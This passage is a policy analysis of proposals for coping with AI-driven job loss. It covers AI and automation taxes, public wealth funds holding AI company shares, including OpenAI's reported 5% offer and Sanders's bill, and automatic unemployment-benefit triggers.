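**Corporate income.** In the example above, raising the tax rate from 21% to 26% would replace all the lost federal revenue, but not the money missing from the trust funds. Revenue also depends on what companies can deduct, which often includes the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it and the interest on money they borrowed to pay for it. Korinek and Lockwood write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that, together, these deductions can turn the tax into a subsidy for debt-financed investment.

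Profit shifting is the other weakness. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that Apple and Google each pay about 15.6% in tax worldwide. It proposes higher rates for the largest and most profitable multinationals, building on an international agreement for a 15% minimum tax. That agreement is going ahead, but it does not currently apply to American multinationals, which the plan would most need to reach.

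**Sustained AI returns.** A tax on sustained AI returns is in principle the best of the AI taxes. Suppose a company has invested $100 billion and the law sets a normal return at 8%. A tax on annual profit above $8 billion would not discourage the investment. Economists call this excess profit a rent, and it is hard to identify in practice because an AI company's huge profit may be the reward for a gamble that most of its rivals lost. Korinek and Lockwood say that a tax on rents has to treat gains and losses alike, so the government would have to share the cost of failures. OpenAI's word "sustained" suggests averaging over several years, which would at least spare a company with one lucky year.

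**Automated labor.** Nobody has a good way to measure automated labor as a tax base. A payroll program does work that clerks once did, but no tax office could say how many clerks it replaces. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) call a payroll-style tax the most natural fit for lost payroll revenue, but note that the "pay" of an AI worker is hard to measure. Such a tax could also be unfair, because an insurer that lays off 500 claims handlers would owe it while a new competitor that never hired any would not. South Korea's 2018 policy, often called the first robot tax, avoided the measurement problem by reducing an existing tax credit for automation equipment.

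PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base* reports that OpenAI compares its proposed incentives for keeping and retraining workers to existing incentives for research spending. A credit for every existing employee would mostly reward companies for keeping jobs they never meant to cut. A credit for additional payroll would waste less money, but Congress would have to choose a base year and stop companies from moving staff between subsidiaries to claim it.

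**Computing power and usage.** A token tax is easy to collect from a company that sells access to its models, but Faivre and Cen note that it misses most of the computing used for training and encourages firms to develop AI in-house. A sales tax on computing time also covers training, but not companies that use their own data centers. Extending it to them would require a charge per unit of computing, since they pay no market price for using their own machines.

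Electricity is much easier to measure, and Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' power use. Such a tax makes sense for local grid costs, but power use is a poor guide to how many jobs a model has replaced. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would instead have large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares.

### Whether to tax automation at all

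Public finance textbooks mostly recommend taxing people's income or spending, not the tools that businesses use. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the classic argument in 1971. Suppose a program that costs $10 saves $12 of labor. If a $3 tax stops a company from buying it, society loses $2 and the government collects nothing. The government would do better to let the company buy the program and tax the resulting income. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that this holds even when every available tax does some harm, provided the government has enough different taxes to adjust the price of each good and each kind of labor separately.

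*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. In the model, the tax office can see what people earn but not what kind of work they do. If it sends generous payments to everyone with a routine worker's income, some better-paid people will work fewer hours to qualify. A robot tax avoids this problem by narrowing the wage gap between routine and other workers.

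Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best robot tax was 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older workers who can no longer change occupation, and ends once they retire, because younger people can still choose other skills. Ending it would take unusual political discipline, since every later government would be tempted to keep the tax to help the routine workers of its own time. Guerreiro and colleagues reject Bill Gates's argument that taxes on robots should replace those paid by the workers they displace, because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue.

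Costinot and Werning reached a similar result by a different method in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They derived formulas for the best tax from evidence on how robots affect the distribution of wages, with few assumptions about the rest of the economy. Given current US income taxes, they put the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* They also found that the best rate may fall as automation increases, even while inequality grows.

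Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) make the strongest case for intervention. They argue that US taxes already favor machines, with an effective rate of at least 25% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. In the example of the $60,000 worker, an AI priced at $62,000 would cost $2,000 more than the worker's wage, but the employer would still save $2,590 by avoiding payroll tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo would prefer to tax labor less and capital more. They suggest a separate tax of about 10% on automation only if Congress can't do that, and estimate that it would raise employment by roughly 1%.

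These studies mostly concern industrial robots, and AI may affect different people. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a theoretical note, finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) uses a model calibrated to the US economy and finds that, in its main case, the best policy is no robot tax and a small tax on capital income. When machines can very easily replace unskilled workers, the study favors a higher consumption tax, with the revenue going to those workers.

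None of this research supports replacing payroll taxes with an automation tax. The highest of these rates, 10%, would raise only $1,000 on the $10,000 AI bill, against $9,180 in lost payroll tax.

### Slowing AI or raising money

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an article for the nonpartisan Tax Policy Center, argue that lawmakers need to decide whether an AI tax is meant to slow the use of AI or raise money, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax.

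To recover the full $9,180 lost when AI replaces the worker, Congress would have to tax the $10,000 AI bill at about 92%. The employer would still save more than $45,000, so the job would disappear anyway. But the same tax would stop a clinic from spending $10,000 on AI that saves $12,000 of a nurse's paperwork. The tax would therefore discourage modestly helpful uses of AI more than uses that replace workers cheaply. A 5% tax would do little harm to either use, but even if American businesses and consumers spent $500 billion a year on AI services, it would raise at most $25 billion, compared with about $1.7 trillion from federal payroll taxes.

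Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI. They mention higher corporate and capital gains rates, an end to the exemption for capital gains at death, and a broad consumption tax. Analysts from the Tax Foundation, which has since won one of OpenAI's grants, argued in Fortune (2026) that speculation about future jobs is a bad reason to abandon low rates, broad bases and light taxation of investment. That objection is fair against a special AI tax but weaker against ending the exemption at death, which would broaden the tax base.

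Korinek and Lockwood also want to avoid discouraging investment, but they consider a much more extreme future in which machines can do almost all valuable work. As labor's share of income approaches zero, so does the most a wage tax can raise. They would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, which also reach people who live off their wealth. A steady 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Token taxes could be part of this system if they applied only to personal use. Taxes on computing power would become important later, if AI systems came to own most capital and used its output for their own purposes.

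The United States has never had a national consumption tax of this kind. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they would also pay a larger share of it in tax unless the government sent money back to them. Korinek and Lockwood's model includes an equal payment to everyone. In other models, the effect of a capital tax also depends on how governments spend the money. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a capital tax reduces inequality more when it pays for a universal basic income than when it subsidizes wages, and it increases inequality when it subsidizes AI.

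Congress doesn't need to choose yet between taxing capital and taxing consumption in the long run. Taxing capital gains at death and making profit shifting harder would raise money under either system, and both changes would matter more if AI enriches owners of capital.

### Vinod Khosla's alternative

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, proposed a simpler plan in March 2026. It would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and abolish federal income tax for the more than 100 million Americans who earn less than $100,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). Khosla says the plan wouldn't raise the overall tax burden, and supports this with an estimate that people making over $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains taxes.

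That figure shows who pays the tax now but doesn't show how much more they would pay at a higher rate. Tax returns reporting income under about $100,000 account for roughly an eighth of federal income tax, or about $300 billion a year. The Penn Wharton estimates suggest that higher capital gains rates would raise far less than that, even if gains were no longer exempt at death.

The exemption's $100,000 threshold also needs work. A single person earning $100,000 in 2026 owes about $13,170 in federal income tax. If the exemption stopped at that income, a one-dollar raise could cost that person more than $13,000. Congress could phase the exemption out, but people in the phase-out range would then face much higher tax rates on each extra dollar. Exempting everyone's first $100,000 would avoid this jump in tax but would reduce federal revenue far more.

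Khosla's plan would save the $60,000 worker $5,020, which is more immediate help than anything in OpenAI's tax section. But it leaves the payroll tax unchanged, so the employer would still pay $4,590 on top of wages and have the same reason to replace the worker with AI. Social Security would still lose its $7,440 when the worker was replaced. Cutting payroll taxes would address the employer's incentive directly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. But they warn that paying for Social Security and Medicare out of general revenue would weaken the idea that workers have earned their benefits, which has helped protect both programs politically.

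## Setting up a public wealth fund

The public wealth fund in OpenAI's blueprint would spread the ownership of AI as well as the income from it. Higher taxes on capital would take part of that income but wouldn't change who owns AI. In a passage that Gardels quotes, OpenAI suggests that the fund could invest in AI companies and in the firms that use their products. Legislators would have to decide almost everything else, starting with where the money comes from.

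### Seeding the fund

Alaska and Norway, the usual models for a public wealth fund, financed theirs with oil revenue. The US government has no comparable surplus. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that economists on the left and right warn a federal fund would push a government already in deficit further into debt.

Donated shares avoid that problem, because the company issues new shares and gives them to the fund, so taxpayers pay nothing. OpenAI has discussed giving between 1% and 5% of itself, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company. One of them is the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*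 (2026) puts the charity's shares at about $140 billion at the end of 2025, so a 5% gift of new shares would cost it roughly $7 billion. Part of the public's gain would therefore come from a charity that already has a duty to serve the public. The company also chooses how much to give, and its rivals don't have to match the gift.

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) suggested a far larger fund, the "American Equity Fund", which would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies every year, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, payable in dollars. He argued that companies can disguise their profits, defer them or move them offshore, and that a tax in shares gives citizens and investors the same interest in a company's success. The share tax is also easy to calculate, because the tax office has to value a company only to decide whether it is large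 enough to owe the tax, and then counts its shares.

Each year the levy would leave the other shareholders with 97.5% of what they had. If the fund never sold, its share of a company after *n* years would be 1 − 0.975ⁿ, which is 22% after ten years, 40% after twenty and a majority after 28. OpenAI's 5% is about what Altman's levy would collect in two years.

That would be a heavy tax on investors. A share that returned 8% a year would return about 5.3% after the levy, and the company would owe it even in years when it lost money. Altman assumed that the two levies would reduce the value of companies and land by 15%. A simple calculation suggests a larger fall. If a company pays out 4% of its value to shareholders each year and the levy takes 2.5% of their stake, new buyers would need a payout of 6.5% of the share price to earn the same return as before, so the price would have to fall by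 38%. The fall would be smaller if investors accepted lower returns because every large company faced the same levy.

Altman anticipated that companies might try to avoid the tax. A test based on American revenue would catch those that moved abroad, and private companies could let the tax build up for a few years until they listed their shares. He thought a bigger problem was that companies might pay out cash to shareholders instead of reinvesting it.

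The land levy also has a legal problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. The 1913 amendment exempts only income taxes. Altman did want a constitutional amendment, but to limit the tax rate so that people couldn't keep voting themselves more money.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to pay. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public would own half of the AI business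 and none of the rest.

The threshold is badly designed. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would keep all its stock, while one with $200 million would lose half. Because the tax also applies to companies that reach the threshold later, startup investors would have to allow for it from the beginning. A rate that rose gradually with revenue would work better. The wording also needs care, because a company that issued new shares equal to 50% of its existing ones would give the fund only a third of the total. The summary calls the tax an excise, but opponents would surely argue in court that it is a direct tax on property.

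Analysts quoted by The Center Square said the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore, and one called it "nutty". The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but it could not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

Cash taxes would let the fund buy a wide range of assets from the beginning. Sen. Kelly's office has published a plan for a fund that AI companies would help pay for, though the fund's aims include maintaining education and infrastructure. A fund built from cash taxes would grow slowly. The 5% tax on AI services considered earlier would raise at most $25 billion a year. Investing that amount every year for twenty years, at a return of 5% above inflation, would produce about $830 billion, enough to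 pay each US resident just under $100 a year. As long as the government runs a deficit, it would also have to borrow another dollar for every dollar of tax it puts into the fund.

Borrowing openly would have much the same effect. If the Treasury borrowed $1 trillion at 4% and bought shares that returned 7%, the fund would gain $30 billion a year after interest, or about $88 per resident. If share prices then fell by 20%, it would lose $200 billion and still owe $40 billion in interest.

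Of these methods, only a tax paid in shares could build a very large fund without federal borrowing. The tax needn't start at 2.5%. Altman would have delayed the full rate until the economy had grown by 50%.

### What the fund may own

A fund seeded with OpenAI shares would begin with a single risky investment. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The lower target would reduce the value of a 5% stake by $7.5 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported progress in November, but the company had not completed the round by 1 December. It expects to sell shares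 to the public in the first half of 2027. Until then, the fund would have trouble selling a large stake at a reliable price.

One argument for holding AI shares anyway is that they work as insurance, because they should pay most if AI companies capture income that workers lose. But nobody knows which companies those will be. AI developers might make very little if competition between them is strong, and the profits might go instead to chipmakers, or to insurers that no longer need claims staff. A wide range of shares is better insurance against these outcomes, so the blueprint is right to include companies that adopt AI.

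Even a fund that tracked the American stock market would depend heavily on AI. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Norway dealt with a similar problem by investing its oil money only abroad, so that a slump in its home economy wouldn't hit the fund as hard. It also limits the fund to 10% of the voting shares in any one company. An American law could require the fund to sell donated shares on a fixed schedule, so that politicians couldn't choose when to sell, and to invest the proceeds in a worldwide index.

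Supporters of government stakes can point to Intel, the chipmaker in which Washington took 9.9% in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had since risen nearly 400%, during a broad rally in chip stocks. This single success is little evidence of how other government investments would perform.

### Who governs the fund and votes its shares

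The United States already owns stakes in many companies but has no fund to hold them. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counted 30 investments worth $26.7 billion, made separately by several departments and a development finance agency. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that income from these holdings returns to the government without being earmarked for a particular use. Schena adds that President Donald Trump raised the idea of a national fund in February 2025, but his administration had made little progress on it.

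In Norway, the finance ministry sets the investment rules and a unit of the central bank carries them out. The fund's main task is to earn a good return at acceptable risk. Under Sanders's proposal, by contrast, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats.

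The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals conflict. Delaying a dangerous model, for example, would make the public safer but leave the fund with less money. With five goals to choose from, the commissioners could justify almost any vote. Their independence would depend heavily on whether a president could dismiss them at will.

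At Intel, by contrast, the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. This keeps officials out of business decisions, but it gives management the support of nearly 10% of the votes. The fund could stay passive in better ways, by holding nonvoting shares or casting its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If it votes independently, it could publish how it plans to vote before each meeting, as Norway's fund does.

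A 5% vote at OpenAI would make little difference because the foundation appoints the company's board. Sanders's bill tries to prevent companies from handing over only shares with weak rights by requiring them to hand over shares in exact proportion to all their existing equity. For safety, legislation is a better tool than shareholder votes because it applies equally to companies in which the fund owns nothing, and a company can challenge it in court.

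### What the fund pays, and to whom

A 5% stake in OpenAI is large in total but small when divided among about 342 million people. The table uses an annual payout of 4% of the fund's value, a rate the fund might be able to sustain. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the AI industry implies a total value of about $14 trillion.

| Seed | Size of fund | Value per resident | Yearly payment |
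|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 22% of the same companies, after ten years of Altman's levy | $3.1 trillion | $9,100 | $360 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| Fund needed to pay everyone $1,000 a year | $8.5 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |

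Sanders promises more than $1,000 a year per person, based on a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% annually. But his bill would also use that money for health care, education and housing, which would reduce the checks. Fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their earnings or lose money, so the fund might have to sell up to $350 billion of stock every year to make its payments. If it did so for ten years, its stake in the industry would fall from half to about 30%. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would not have paid for the shares, but a fall in their price would still reduce everyone's payment.

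Altman's 2021 estimate was much higher, at $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults after a decade. He assumed that US companies and land would double in value to $160 trillion and then lose 15% because of the tax. A 2.5% levy on the remaining value would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 per adult. To pay that much, the fund would have to give away the whole levy every year. About $8,500 would arrive as shares, which people would have to sell to get cash.

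Alaska already makes a payment like this. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund and to spend only the earnings. The fund now holds $91 billion, according to Schena. It has paid a dividend to residents, including children, every year since 1982. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022, was $1,000 in 2025 and is $1,200 in 2026.

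Alaska's payments to residents could be several times larger. Since 2018 the state has allowed itself to draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, which comes to more than $5,000 per resident, but most of that now goes into the state budget. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete with other spending. Congress would likely be tempted to divert a national fund's income too. If it wants people to receive a certain share of that income, it has to write the share into law, though a later Congress could still change it.

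In the best-known study of the dividend's effect on work, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska after 1982 with a weighted combination of other states whose job markets had behaved similarly before the dividend began. They found no effect on the proportion of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less, but recipients also spent their dividends locally, which created jobs. Mouhcine Guettabi and colleagues later studied the months after each payment and also found more demand for workers and somewhat less willingness to work.

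Alaska is better evidence on this question than short experiments with cash payments, because everyone in the state receives the dividend and expects it to continue. It is good evidence that $1,000 or $2,000 a year doesn't cause people to leave their jobs, but we can't infer from it what $13,500 would do.

Norway pays no personal dividend. Its fund holds more than $2 trillion, which Zuckerman calculates is over $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend an average of about 3% of the fund a year, or some $11,700 per person, through the ordinary budget, so Norwegians receive their share as public services and lower taxes. This gives more help to people who are ill or out of work, and parliament can spend more in a recession. But Alaskans can see exactly what they lose when politicians reduce their dividend, which is probably one reason it has survived for more than forty years.

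The proposals also differ on who should benefit. Altman's essay would pay citizens over 18, the blueprint would give every citizen a stake, and Sanders's office says the benefits should go to everyone in America. Axios reports that shares from AI companies could go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would leave out today's adult workers, the people most at risk of losing income to AI. Congress would also have to change the accounts' rules, which allow only broad index funds. Anthropic, a rival company that makes Claude, has suggested universal "capital accounts" with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Altman has lately favored access to computing power over fixed cash payments.

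If the fund is small, it makes more sense to pay a small group of people. A 5% stake in OpenAI at its target valuation would pay out $2.5 billion a year. That is $7 for every resident, or nearly $700 for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the country each year.

Whatever the group, the law should set a minimum payout. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of the $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights it held at the end of the year. If a public fund owned 5% of OpenAI and paid out at the foundation's 2025 rate, each American would get about three cents a year. The foundation has since promised $250 million to help workers and communities cope with AI.

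### From Trump's "partnership" to the 5% talks

OpenAI had been discussing public ownership with the White House months before it published the blueprint. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that the company first made its proposal more than a year earlier.

Trump made the idea public on 5 June, when he told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The next day, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. Vice President JD Vance later said that the president preferred equity to cash payouts.

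Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. In a survey that month, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and their control ends in January 2027.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) adds that the government would hold the shares through a new public vehicle and pay nothing for them. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were "very preliminary", and Axios reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Intel purchase didn't need one, because officials used money from an earlier law on chip manufacturing.

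OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but none volunteered. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part. Anthropic's position was the most surprising, because it had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out". Musk preferred federal checks, which he calls "universal high income".

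Neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026, but interest in the idea has continued beyond the talks. In October, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind. Officials who accept a stake now should assume that their opponents will one day control it.

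### The government as owner and regulator

When the 5% proposal became public, the White House had not yet decided when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Zuckerman suspects that this is part of the appeal for AI companies, which may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. The talks had begun long before the dispute over the release, so the offer's timing doesn't prove the investors right.

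The direct financial conflict of interest is small. If a decision to delay a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion, less than a thousandth of annual federal spending. The government already has a larger interest in corporate success because it taxes profits at 21%. But a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor OpenAI over other American companies, which the tax does not. An official could do so by approving OpenAI's models faster than a rival's or by awarding it more contracts.

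If the government held equal stakes in every large AI company, it would lose most of its reason to favor one over another. But it could still favor them all over a startup, and it would still profit from weaker rules for the whole industry. Paying dividends to voters could make this worse, because a president who delayed a model's release might also reduce everyone's check. A broad index fund with no voting rights would largely solve the problem, because AI rules would affect its total value much less. Separating the fund's managers from the officials who test models, and forbidding the two groups from discussing individual companies, would also help.

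A public stake could also persuade lenders that the government would rescue an AI company in trouble. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby doubted that OpenAI was in good financial health and said that it was certainly losing money. Sanders's bill bars the fund from spending its money on bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one another way. Investors once lent cheaply to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they expected a rescue, even though the law said that the government did not guarantee their debts, and the government did rescue both in 2008. A 5% holding would give the government only a weak reason to save a company, but the reason would be much stronger if the public owned half of the industry and every voter received a yearly payment from that stake.

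### Altman's case against nationalization

Axios asked Altman in his April interview why the government shouldn't nationalize OpenAI and its competitors. He said that OpenAI used to say the government should be doing this work, and that "in a different time" it would have, as it did with the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the interstate highways. He thought the United States had to build superintelligence in line with its democratic values before anyone else did, but that a government project "probably wouldn't work" today. He called that sad and said that companies and the government would need a very deep partnership.

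Altman's historical examples partly undermine his argument about who can build the technology. Private contractors did much of the work on all three projects he cites, while the government paid for it and set the goals, so a government that couldn't run an AI laboratory might still hire one. His argument about speed is stronger, because a forced takeover could drive away researchers and tie up the companies in court for years.

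None of this counts against public ownership of shares. Norway's fund owns parts of thousands of companies and runs none of them, and the 5% plan wouldn't involve running companies either. Sanders's bill is much closer to nationalization, because it would give a federal commission half of the votes and direct it to use them. Altman's objection applies to that bill only if the commissioners tried to manage the companies. A law could prevent this by limiting their votes to a few listed matters, such as mergers or a move abroad.

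## Making the safety net expand automatically

OpenAI's automatic safety net would concentrate help on the people AI displaces, and would start paying when disruption appeared in the data, without a new vote in Congress. A wealth fund would pay people the same amount whether or not they had lost their jobs, and it could take decades to grow large enough to matter.

In wording that Crews quotes, OpenAI asks policymakers to "define a package of temporary, expanded safety nets" that grows when measures of disruption pass a threshold and later phases out. To turn this into law, a legislator would have to:

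1. choose a statistic that a public agency publishes regularly;
2. set the level at which help starts;
3. fix the package, which in OpenAI's version could include longer or more flexible unemployment benefits, wage insurance, fast cash payments and training vouchers;
4. write a rule for ending it.

### Triggers the United States already has

Most states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits, a program Congress created in 1970, automatically adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. The federal government and the state each pay half of the benefits for those extra weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026).

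Bell, Hedin and colleagues describe two tests for starting the extra weeks of benefits in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers*. Under the claims test, the extra weeks begin when the share of covered workers claiming regular benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years. States can also adopt a survey test, which uses the ordinary unemployment rate. If that rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years, people get 13 more weeks, or 20 if the average is at least 8%.

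The claims test is seriously flawed because, since 1980, it has left out people already on extended benefits. The rate therefore falls as people run out of regular benefits, even if none of them finds work. Minnesota's extra weeks ended in December 2020 because the official rate had fallen to 4.80%. Bell and colleagues calculated that it would have been 7.41% if it had included everyone on extended programs. The same flaw ended the extra weeks early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people were receiving them.

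Claims can also fall because fewer unemployed people apply or qualify. *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*, by the worker advocacy group NELP, reports that Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, while the number of people who applied and qualified for benefits fell by 12.8%.

The comparison with earlier years would be a problem if AI's effects lasted. If AI pushed a state's unemployment rate to 9% and kept it there, the extra weeks would stop after two years because the rate would no longer be higher than in those earlier years. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to allow a comparison with a third earlier year to avoid this.

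In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a national trigger for cash payments to households worth about 0.7% of GDP. The trigger, known as the Sahm rule, is met when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. The rule had a very good record in past recessions, but it was late in 2020. The figures that met it came out on 8 May, six weeks after Congress had passed its own payments. The rule was met again in August 2024, after unemployment reached 4.3%, but no recession followed. Sahm's payments would have cost about $200 billion that time, in an economy of about $29 trillion.

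### Attributing job loss to AI

None of these triggers depends on why people are out of work. A safety net for AI displacement seems to require knowing the cause. The United States has tried to determine the cause of job losses before, through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave extra help to workers who lost their jobs because of trade. They first had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade was responsible.

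In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that workers whose petitions the department denied looked much like those whose petitions it approved. That suggests the investigations often treated people with similar needs differently. AI would make the investigators' job even harder. They could check whether imports had risen, but a bank that uses AI to draft reports and hires twenty fewer graduates leaves no comparable record, and no graduate could prove that one of those jobs would have been theirs.

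Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's mention of "industry-specific displacement" could bring back the trade program's narrow rules. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance instead, because it already exists in every state and responds to any kind of shock.

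Congress could still use statistics on occupations exposed to AI to decide when help begins, then offer that help to anyone who loses a job or can't find a first one. Some of the money would go to people AI hadn't affected, but nobody would have to prove why an employer let them go.

### Two triggers on late-2026 figures

Most current proposals would expand aid based on total unemployment. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, a Senate bill, would lower the survey test's threshold to 5.5%. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes introducing wage insurance and training grants at around 5% unemployment and expanding unemployment benefits at around 10%. It also recommends that governments track wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income.

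The alternative is to watch the occupations most exposed to AI. The table compares both approaches using national figures, although Extended Benefits depends on each state's figures. The 10% threshold in the last row is only an illustration. The 1.5% claims figure comes from the Department of Labor.

| Trigger | Fires at | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits, claims test | 5% of covered workers | 1.5% (January 2026) | Off |
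| Extended Benefits, survey test | 6.5% unemployment over three months | 4.1% (September–November 2026) | Off |
| Senate bill | 5.5% unemployment over three months | 4.1% (September–November 2026) | Off |
| Sahm rule | Rise of half a point | Unemployment falling | Off |
| Anthropic's higher benefits | About 10% unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | Off |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | 10% | 19% (June 2026) | On |

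The unemployment triggers haven't been activated because companies are laying off so few people. New claims for benefits fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). Rugaber calls this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market and notes that some companies may be delaying hiring while they introduce AI (*Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically*, 2026).

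The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* argues that hiring and participation may be better measures, because many people whom AI shuts out of work will never count as unemployed. The American labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November, Rainey reports, though many of those people had probably retired or left the country. Even if all 1 million counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%, too low to activate any trigger that uses a fixed unemployment rate.

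A trigger based on exposed occupations would catch a hiring problem much earlier, but it could fire when nobody was worse off. If employment in exposed occupations stayed flat while employment elsewhere grew by 25%, the gap would be 20%. The trigger should therefore also require a fall in employment in the exposed group, which has already happened. It would also need better data than one payroll company's records. States already collect most workers' wages every quarter to run unemployment insurance, and Congress could require employers to add each worker's occupation.

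Researchers can't yet say how much of the 19% gap AI caused, so a trigger that fired today might be a false alarm. The cost would depend mostly on what the package included. About 5.4 million people started receiving unemployment benefits in fiscal 2025, averaging $464 a week. If a third of them used up their regular benefits and then claimed 13 more weeks, that would cost about an extra $11 billion. Sending every household cash on the scale Sahm proposed would cost nearly twenty times as much.

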